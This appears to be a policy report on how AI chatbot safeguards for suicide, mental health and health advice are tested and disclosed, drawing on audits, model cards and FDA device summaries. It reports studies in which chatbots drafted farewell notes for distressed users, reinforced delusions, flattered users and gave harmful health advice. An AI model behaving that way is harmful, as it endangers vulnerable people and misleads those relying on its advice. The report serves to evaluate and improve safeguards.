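Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of the second type in August 2026. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. The test covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, which it used to make the simulated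 users more realistic.

Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes or stories about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note.

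Mpathic, a company that the leading AI labs pay for advice on such conversations, found a similar pattern using scripts written by clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate test on eating disorders. The six models mostly responded adequately when the user stated the risk openly, but did worse when the signs were indirect, as when a user presented disordered eating as discipline or fitness.

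Both tests reveal failures that a single prompt would probably miss and that a parent or a school could act on. Neither measures how often these failures occur in real use, because the testers chose to simulate people in trouble. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a chatbot mishandled a hypothetical 20% of simulated conversations with such users, and real users behaved the same way, it would fail about 14 of every 100,000 weekly users. The assumption about real users is weak, because simulated patients predicted real ones poorly in the medical trial.

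Some test makers state these limits themselves. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated crisis conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians, warns that a high score does not measure real-world harm or justify releasing a mental health product. Its criteria also assume American crisis services, so a good score is little evidence of how the chatbot would treat a user in Manchester. A deployer that quotes the score should have to quote the warning too.

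### Audits of real conversations

An audit counts the failures in a sample of real user conversations, so in principle it directly measures how often failures occur. Two recent audits produced very different results, partly because they counted different things.

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash with scripted prompts and with 20,000 real conversations. Ash gave safe replies almost every time on two of the four scripted test sets. On the third, 0.4% of its replies to prompts about self-harm and suicide were harmful, as were 8.4% of its replies to prompts about eating disorders. Those rates rose to 10% and 18% in a second round, when the testers added that the answer was for a presentation. The fourth set measured how often a chatbot directly answered questions about suicide. Ash did so 11% of the time, although some of those questions were harmless requests for statistics.

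Among the 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found only three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resource from either the model or the detector. They found no such case involving suicide.

To find these misses, an AI judge read every conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly containing suicidal or self-harm content. Ash's detector had already caught 456 of those, so psychologists reviewed the rest. They found the 80 misses described earlier, and the model had offered crisis resources in all but three. In one of the three, the user had typed only the letters "SH" in a final message. In another, Ash had persuaded the user to contact someone but had given no phone number.

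The three misses are a lower bound, as the researchers acknowledge, because a conversation that both the judge and the detector missed never reached a psychologist. The researchers also raised the threshold for review partway through the audit. One flag in four readings was enough to send a September 2025 conversation to review, but December conversations needed three flags, which left fewer chances to find a miss. All three misses came from September, so finding none in December is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

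The failure rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. The researchers report a rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations, but the psychologists found no real risk in many of those. If all 456 conversations that the detector caught were dangerous, the judge and the psychologists together identified 536 dangerous conversations. The detector alone missed 80 of them, or 15%, and the whole product missed three, or 0.6%. A deployer could truthfully publish 15%, 0.6%, 0.38% or 0.015% from the same audit.

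Scripted tests may exaggerate danger, and the researchers argue that such tests may misestimate performance in real use, but their comparison can't establish by how much. The scripted tests ran the Ash model without its detector and checked for harmful content, while the audit covered the complete product and checked for missing crisis resources. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the work, though few could get the conversations.

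For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) avoided that problem by paying 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. These contained 15,555 conversations about health. An AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the replies for safety on a seven-point scale, and the researchers labelled a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored three or less.

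About one in five conversations was high-risk, and the rate ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. It was 8% to 12% for general health information but 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition. Common problems included wrong or harmful advice and failure to send the user to a doctor. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an exposed infant.

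The judge then rescored 5,657 of the conversations, this time using a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in every country, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. The rise was largest for fitness advice, at 26 to 30 points, because fasting or lifting heavy weights may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or recent surgery. Tests that score each reply on its own would miss this failure, which should matter more as chatbots remember more about their users.

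The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. The judge was an AI model, and the paper reports no check of its safety scores by clinicians. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete problem in each, but already knew they were labeled high-risk. Giving a judge a list of someone's illnesses may also bias it toward finding danger. The donors were paid crowdworkers, and the rescored conversations were already riskier than average.

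The study also found that the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, though the newest, GPT-5.2, had a lower rate in two countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cannot tell why the rate rose. Newer models may refuse less often or keep people talking for longer. Longer conversations would raise the rate even if individual replies were equally safe, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply. Deployers should not assume that a newer model will be at least as safe as their old figures indicate.

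### Advice that leans in one direction

Every study so far marks replies or decisions as right or wrong. This method misses some effects of a safeguard, because each reply is defensible and any problem lies in the overall tendency.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before their appointment. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of mentions of antibiotics and 91% of mentions of traditional Chinese medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caveat 94.5% of the time.

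The patients' treatment shifted in the same direction. Among those offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot, so the effect on users was probably about five times as large. Total spending did not change, and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term.

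Chen and colleagues attribute the lean to safeguards that developers add to limit their legal liability. A developer could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, but patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. The evidence for this motive is indirect, and the lean may have been medically sound in some cases, since doctors often overprescribe antibiotics. The researchers don't claim to know whether patients were better off overall.

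The first step is the useful one for disclosure, and it required only the chatbot's logs. Anyone who had seen the tally of warnings and recommendations before the experiment could have predicted the direction of both effects, though not their size. The same method would work for a financial chatbot that attaches warnings to shares but not to savings accounts.

### Why the failure rates differ so much

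The studies with the clearest failure rates range from 65% to 0.015%:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Which cases | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Three models with real people using them | Ten written scenarios | The person named no relevant condition | Over 65% |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Four emergencies, each in 16 versions | Advice less urgent than the emergency department | 52% |
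| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT over three years | Users' own health conversations | An AI judge scored the worst reply at three or less out of seven | 21% to 26% |
| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash with all its safeguards | Random sample of real conversations | Self-harm content and no crisis resource | 0.015% |

These figures are compatible. A reply that offers a crisis line and then drafts a farewell note would pass the Ash audit, which checked only whether the user got a crisis resource, but Transluce would record it as harmful behaviour. The Ash rate is also low because most conversations contain no danger, whereas every case behind the 52% was an emergency. The products differ too, and a specialised mental health app may well be safer in a crisis than a general chatbot.

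So a failure rate on its own is close to useless. With every rate, deployers should be required to disclose exactly which product and safeguards they tested, how they chose the cases, what they counted as a failure, and who marked the replies. If an AI model marked the replies, they should also report how often clinicians or other experts agreed with it. Where the answer format could change the result, as it did with the emergency cases, they should publish results for at least two formats.

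### Which results a rule should require

Deployers can publish results from knowledge benchmarks, but a rule should give them no credit for doing so, because these benchmarks fail both parts of the prediction test and may give false reassurance.

To find failures that are common among ordinary users, a deployer should run a trial with real people before release, using the finished product and the kinds of decision it expects people to bring. In their trial, Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total. The doctors, software and analysis would have cost more, but a company with a million conversations a month could afford a trial of this size. A very small deployer could run a shorter trial with a few hundred people and still learn whether users misunderstand the advice.

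Trials work badly for rare dangers. A trial with 2,400 responses would probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and no ethical trial would put people in a suicidal crisis to see what the chatbot does. Scripted prompts and long conversations work better because testers can create the dangerous case on purpose. The rule should require deployers to describe in words the failures they found, such as "the crisis banner may not appear if the user includes medical results", because these tests are much better for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur.

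Lawmakers should be wary of writing a particular test set into the rule. Ash and the GPT models already score close to 100% on two of the public sets, so these sets no longer separate good products from bad ones. *DistressBench* also warns that training a model directly on its marking criteria would make the test less informative. A rule can instead specify the situations the tests must cover, including indirect signs of distress, requests for help with a task, and users whose earlier messages change what is safe for them.

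A deployer can measure how often rare failures happen only by auditing real conversations, and a new product has none. The deployer could start with a limited release and audit that. If it is updating an existing product, it could publish the audit of the previous version and list what has changed. Otherwise it should say that it doesn't yet know how often the safeguard fails, and give a date by which it will. Audits also intrude on privacy, because a person or a program has to read people's most sensitive messages. Both audits above relied on users who had agreed to share their conversations, which protects privacy but may leave out the people with the most to hide.

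## What model cards and system cards say about safeguards

AI companies already publish many of their safety tests in model cards and system cards. In 2026 the leading developers' cards cover suicide, eating disorders, emotional dependence and health questions. However, many of the results come from testing a model without its surrounding safeguards, on conversations the company chose because they were difficult. Readers can learn what kinds of failure occur, but seldom how often to expect them in the finished product.

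### From the 2019 proposal to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Above all, they asked for separate test results for different groups of people, and for combinations of those groups, such as older women, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists the miss rate and the false alarm rate by age and sex, with margins of error. A crisis detector also sorts inputs into two classes, so a deployer could use the same format for it with almost no changes. For the example chatbot's detector on its sensitive setting, the card would list a miss rate of 20%, followed by separate rates for teenagers, people writing in Spanish and people who only hint at what they intend.

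Model cards suit a general chatbot less well. A smile detector has one task and two kinds of error, but people ask a chatbot about anything, and the filters and instructions around the model also shape its replies. Developers therefore began to write longer documents that cover more of the product. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, citing earlier model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has more than 70 pages.

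### Tests of distress and self-harm

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several sets of test conversations. The main set, Production Benchmarks, resembles difficult examples from real use. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models had not handled well, because those models had earned nearly perfect scores on its older tests. The score is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, and Astra scored at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

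OpenAI ran these tests without what it calls system-level safeguards, so the scores describe the model alone, even though the document is called a system card. For a harder set on self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent, it also ran the tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on every set.

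Another group of tests covers users under 18, with the protections for minors switched on. The six categories include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI cautions that these tests focus on difficult cases and rare risks, so the scores do not estimate how often failures happen in typical use.

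Anthropic's cards from the summer of 2026 contain some specific warnings. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic disclosed that some of their responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm were worse than earlier models' responses. Updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but that its answers tended to be too long and detailed in some harm-reduction contexts, where a person wants to make a dangerous activity safer. Someone who read that before using Opus 5 could have predicted the kind of failure, but not how often it would happen.

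### Tests of health advice

OpenAI tests health answers with HealthBench, in which an AI model grades responses against criteria written by doctors. On September 22, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. It recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice, but anyone who relied on the scores before then had the wrong figures.

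HealthBench mostly measures how well the model can respond to the question it receives. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed that this can be a poor guide to what people do after talking to the model.

Distress tests have also widened beyond emergencies. On September 23, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships as well as crises, and OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on the benchmark, next to HealthBench and a test with simulated users. Outsiders can check a company's score on an open benchmark, but not on private test conversations.

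Health still takes up little of these documents. According to its contents list, OpenAI's Astra card covers health on pages 17 to 19 and monitoring of the model's reasoning on pages 43 to 70. Similarly, the contents list of a recent Anthropic card shows five pages on mental health (three on suicide and self-harm, two on disordered eating) in a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness. That chapter has no heading for wrong medical, financial or legal advice.

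### Tests of flattery

Sycophancy, or flattery of the user, matters for advice because a person with a bad plan may need to hear that it is bad. The clearest published figures come from Anthropic's December 2025 account of user wellbeing. Anthropic had newer models take over partway through real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. The test is difficult because a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have written already.

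| Model | Appropriate responses about suicide and self-harm | Appropriate responses when earlier replies were sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not given here | 37% |

Anthropic attributes the low scores on the flattery test partly to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive. The test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how often conversations start badly, so Opus 4.5's 10% score does not mean that it flattered 90% of users.

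The figures still show a weakness that does not show up in easier tests. Opus 4.5's 70% score on suicide and self-harm is well below its results for single messages and for longer test conversations. If a company published only the single-message result, its disclosure would be accurate but would omit the situation in which its model did worst.

### Google's model cards

Google publishes a card for each model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists them with dates. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon is dated October 13, 2026. The list has no entry for the Gemini app, where a member of the public would ask for advice.

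Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) lists benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning, coding, using tools and handling long documents, and refers readers to a separate page for the methods. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives changes from the previous model instead of rates. Readers can see whether the new model broke Google's policies more or less often than the old one, but not how often either did. A 10% improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 45% or from 0.5% to 0.45%.

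The list also includes cards for ShieldGemma, a family of safety filters that anyone can download. So a developer can write a card for a safeguard as well as for a model, and a deployer could write one for its crisis detector.

### OpenAI's October 2025 addendum

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives unusually direct evidence of a weakness in a product already in use. It compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from August 15 and one that OpenAI launched on October 3 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's two new test sets are "mental health", which covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance", which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. An AI model graded each response, and the score is the share that did not break OpenAI's policies.

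| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user seeks instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August version therefore gave a prohibited response in 73% of the mental health tests. OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The figure therefore does not show how often the model failed real users with psychosis or mania.

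This choice of cases also exaggerates improvement. Suppose two versions of the example chatbot each mishandle 20% of dangerous conversations, and their errors are independent. A tester collects 1,000 conversations that the old version mishandled and runs both versions on them. If the old version repeats its mistakes, it scores 0, while the new one scores about 0.80. The new version looks far safer, even though users would be no better off with it.

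The improvement in ChatGPT was probably real, though smaller than the table suggests. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI estimated from recent real traffic that the update had reduced undesired responses by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the 90% and 95% implied by the test scores. Outside evidence also points to improvement. Transluce found in August 2026 that the newest models from several companies reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

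On the same day, OpenAI published different scores for what sounds like the same behaviour. The Decoder reports that, in the announcement, appropriate responses about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, while the addendum's self-harm scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890. The announcement measured compliance with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, while the addendum measured whether a response avoided prohibited content, which a response can do and still be little help to someone in danger.

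In the addendum, OpenAI also gives no margins of error and does not state whether detectors or banners were running, both of which matter to anyone reusing its figures. According to the announcement, the mental health test had more than 1,000 conversations, so the sampling error on 0.926 would be less than two percentage points. That is small compared with the uncertainty about how the test relates to real use.

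OpenAI published the August version's scores on October 27, more than three weeks after replacing it, so users could not see them during the seven weeks it was the default. OpenAI explains that the two new tests did not exist when the August version launched. In the original GPT-5 system card, it did mention that it was working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. A careful reader could have taken this as a sign that the company did not yet know how well its model handled such conversations, but could not have guessed that the model would fail most of the tests.

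However, the October version gave wrong answers slightly more often on SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, where its hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI published this in the same document, and a deployer whose users ask mainly factual questions would have wanted to know it.

### What audits of the documents found

The most detailed audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers companies' disclosures as a whole, including their cards. It scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the model after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged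 36.

The average across companies dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information, but some did withdraw it. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by six and Anthropic's by five.

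A high score on the index is weak evidence about safeguards, since a third of the indicators concern the resources used to build the model. Wan and colleagues' findings on test methods are more relevant. Companies tend to publish results but often leave out the detail that outsiders would need to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model that has trained on the test conversations may score well on them and still fail when a user phrases the same problem differently.

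*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined how information is organised in the documentation of five leading models and in 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different names. A regulator comparing twenty chatbots might therefore have to look for the same fact under up to twenty different headings. A rule requiring standard headings could easily prevent this.

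The *Atlas* then used AI models to score the completeness of documents for 50 models, giving extra weight to safety. xAI scored about 80%, near the top, although it had tied for last in the Transparency Index. The two audits applied different criteria to different documents. A rule that required only a "good transparency score" would let companies choose the audit that suited them.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and often left out limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Many of these cards come from small teams and hobbyists, so the study is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google disclose. It matters more for a deployer that builds a cheap advice app on a free model, which would most need the missing sections.

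The same study offers some evidence that better documentation can benefit developers. The researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. But people who download models are engineers comparing options, so this doesn't show that a consumer chatbot would gain users by publishing its miss rate.

### Missing information and unusable information

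A card can be inadequate because it leaves out information or because nobody can use the information it includes to predict failures. A rule that requires a list of headings fixes only the first problem.

Companies sometimes release a model with no card at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. By April 2025 it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, according to Fortune (2025). A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared. The current list gives the date of the card's latest update, June 27, 2025, so a reader can't tell from it how long the model went without a card.

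The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google DeepMind says it released only as an experimental model. That label makes little difference to someone who asks such a model about chest pain, so a disclosure duty should start when the public can use a product, whatever the company calls the release.

The addendum's 0.273 result is a better example of unusable information. OpenAI disclosed the figure, the kind of danger and a caveat, but readers still can't work out how many people the August version failed. The estimate from real traffic doesn't help either, because OpenAI published the percentage reduction without the rate before or after it. A 65% reduction could mean that the failure rate fell from 40% to 14%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI must have estimated both rates to calculate the reduction, so a rule requiring their disclosure would involve little extra measurement.

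The companies have good reasons for some of their testing choices. OpenAI uses difficult cases because a test on which every model scores 99% can't guide improvement. It runs most tests without the surrounding safeguards because it wants the model to be reasonably safe even when those safeguards fail. Both choices help engineers improve the next model, but users and regulators need to know how the complete product performs in ordinary conversations. Companies should publish that result too, and keep the difficult tests as they are.

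Comparing scores over time is harder. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, markers and test sets change. It therefore retests older models and prints the new results beside Astra's. But the older models may also have changed since launch, so the new results may not describe the version people first used. A company could keep a small part of its test fixed for several years, at the risk that models eventually learn it.

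Privacy is a plausible reason to keep test conversations secret when they derive from real users' messages, but it doesn't apply to simulated conversations. Transluce published its simulated transcripts, the criteria for judging them, over a million judgments by its AI graders, and a template of its legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can therefore dispute particular judgments, which they can't do when a card reports only a single score.

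Companies may also have little to gain from disclosing more. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but have no strong incentive to be highly transparent. If so, companies' voluntary cards will probably stay about as detailed as their competitors'.

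### What a deployer can learn about a model it licenses

The deployer of the example chatbot would read these cards as a customer buying the model, not ChatGPT, so tests without system-level safeguards are an advantage. The Astra card gives the deployer a rough idea of how the model behaves before anyone adds filters, at least on difficult conversations.

A deployer that reads only the summary of Anthropic's June card could miss that the fix for the worse responses about suicide and self-harm was largely in the claude.ai system prompt. A deployer that reaches the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so it would inherit the weakness without the fix and could not assume that its users would be as safe as those on claude.ai. It could learn from the card that it needs to write and test its own instructions on self-harm.

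The results for minors depend even more on the product. Astra applies its stricter limits when a user "is known or predicted to be under 18", and in ChatGPT, OpenAI's age prediction supplies that information. A toymaker using the model would need its own way to identify a user as a child and make the model apply those limits. Otherwise the protections measured by the scores for minors would not take effect in the toy.

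It is uncertain how much it matters overall whether people use a model through an app or an API. Transluce, which had special access to compare the companies' apps with their APIs, found that the apps were not generally safer apart from their banners with crisis resources. Lee and colleagues, however, found a large gap in whether the models asked about a user's safety after a violent quarrel. Transluce's test is the better guide to the general pattern because it used 157 simulated users, while Lee and colleagues' finding comes from one scenario. But a deployer still can't rule out a large difference in the behaviour that matters most for its own users.

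A product's name identifies only some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. A deployer can therefore tell from the name which of those protections it is buying, but neither name identifies a particular set of protections for people in distress. When a deployer modifies an open-weight model, even the behaviour that was tested may change.

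To meet a disclosure duty, a deployer should have to identify the developer's card and the model version it relied on, list what it changed, and publish tests of its own product. Linking to the card should not be enough. Testing need not be expensive, because Transluce released its simulated users and marking criteria along with the transcripts. The deployer of the example chatbot could run the same 157 users against its finished product, once with its detector on and once with it off. The results would show which failures the detector prevents and which remain, but they would not give a failure rate for real users.

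## Reporting safeguard performance and the precedent of medical device summaries

The FDA's device summary is an existing format for publishing how well a risky medical product works, and most of it would also work for a crisis detector. But most AI medical devices reach the US market by an easier route, and more than half of the public summaries for AI devices contain no performance figures. A rule that copies the format must therefore also require those figures.

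### What a device summary contains

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* sets the order of a summary's sections. A manufacturer can submit a draft in any format, but FDA reviewers must rearrange it to match the template.

After some administrative details, the summary states the intended use. This statement names the condition and the patients in whom the device has been tested, and it must match the label word for word. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for a sealant used in spinal surgery does this in one sentence. The contraindications come next. These are the situations in which nobody should use the device because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit. Only known hazards belong there, so a manufacturer can't hide a real danger among theoretical ones.

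The summary then describes the device, its alternatives, and its marketing history, including whether the manufacturer has ever withdrawn it for safety reasons. A summary for FoloToy's teddy bear would have to mention that the company suspended sales.

Laboratory test results go in a table with the pass mark next to each. For the clinical study, the summary gives the dates, the number of sites, the comparison group, who could and couldn't enrol, and what counted as success. It also has to account for everyone who enrolled and show how many contributed to the final result. Reviewers compare the participants with the people who have the disease by sex, age and race, and can add other characteristics such as primary language. If the two groups differ substantially, the summary must explain why the results still apply.

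The results include every adverse effect seen in the study, with its number and rate, and the cause of any device failure. Where the summary breaks results down by group, it must state whether the study was large enough to detect differences between them. If nobody analysed a group, the summary must say so. It also discloses whether an approval for children relies on existing data from adults or other age groups, and whether the investigators had a financial interest in the device.

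In the last main part, the FDA gives its reasoning. It weighs the probable benefits against the risks, discusses how uncertain the evidence is, and explains any disagreement with its outside advisers. The equivalent for a crisis detector would explain why a particular miss rate was good enough for release.

The template tells reviewers to present the evidence, "both positive and negative". FDA's *PMA Application Contents* requires the manufacturer's own summary to include inconclusive findings too.

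### Thinner summaries and the European version

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* describes the 510(k) route to market, which is cheaper and faster than the review that leads to a full device summary. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This usually requires no clinical data on safety and effectiveness, so the public summary may contain little beyond a comparison with the older device.

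Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, report that the vast majority of AI devices took this route. They warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because each new device relies on a predecessor that may have had little testing.

A deployer could make the same argument by saying that its chatbot uses the same model as ChatGPT, or that its new version closely resembles the last one. The teddy bear and the two versions of GPT-5 in OpenAI's addendum showed why a rule should not accept either claim in place of results.

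The European Union requires a similar public document, the summary of safety and clinical performance, but only for implants and devices in the highest risk class. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that most AI medical devices therefore have none. The European summary usefully adds a part written for patients. ZimVie, a dental implant maker, presents its *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP)* as a way for both professionals and patients to understand a device's benefits and risks. A table of miss rates would similarly need a plainer explanation alongside it for the chatbot's users.

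### What audits of AI device summaries found

An early audit by Eric Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 126 of 130 AI devices had undergone only retrospective studies, which test a device on existing data. Details about patients were also scarce. The Pew Charitable Trusts cited an analysis of ten AI products for breast imaging in which only one product's public summary gave the racial makeup of the test data.

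A much larger audit in 2025 scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024. The summaries averaged 3.3 out of a possible 17 points for information about how the manufacturer had developed the model and how well it performed. Manufacturers reported no clinical study for nearly half of the devices.

In 2021 the FDA issued nonbinding principles of good practice for AI devices. The average score rose by only 0.88 points afterwards (95% interval 0.54 to 1.23), and the principles may not have caused even that increase, because other things also changed over those years. This is discouraging evidence about whether voluntary principles will produce good safeguard disclosures.

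Reporting was little better for later devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete published figures for sensitivity and specificity, from which a reader could work out the miss and false alarm rates. Only 15.5% had published data on race or ethnicity.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence outside the summaries. Of 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 5, 2025, they linked 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival. None of the 34 trials reported results by language, and almost all excluded children. The researchers found the trials through links on FDA summary pages, so they probably missed some.

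*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the public summaries for 95.5% of devices did not report the demographics of the people in the test data. It cautions that the FDA may have received information that the summaries left out, so an empty summary does not prove that nobody tested the device. But hospitals and patients can't use information that was never made public.

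*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that devices authorised without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. The missing study need not be the cause, since companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways. Even so, a buyer who sees that no clinical study is listed has some evidence that the device is more likely to be recalled.

Each entry in a safeguard summary should therefore contain either a number or the words "not measured", and a few entries, including the miss rate, should require a number.

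### The Epic sepsis model

A number can also be misleading, as hospitals discovered with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic's documentation reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63.

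A hospital can't work out from the AUROC how many patients the model will miss. At the alert threshold used in the Michigan study, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one who had it.

Epic's figure was not false. One of the Michigan researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that because the model took antibiotics into account, it may partly have detected patients whom doctors were already treating. Hospitals could have anticipated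 both problems if Epic had printed its definition of sepsis and the model's inputs next to the score.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Epic's models with outside tests. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside tests |
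|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 on average, 0.54 to 0.72 by hospital |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 by health system |
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Vendors' figures can hold up, and version 2 is clearly better than version 1. But buyers could not tell from the figures alone which would hold up.

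Even with version 2, the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between health systems. It was 14 at one and 37 at another, although all four systems had tuned the model to their own patients. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get a very different miss rate.

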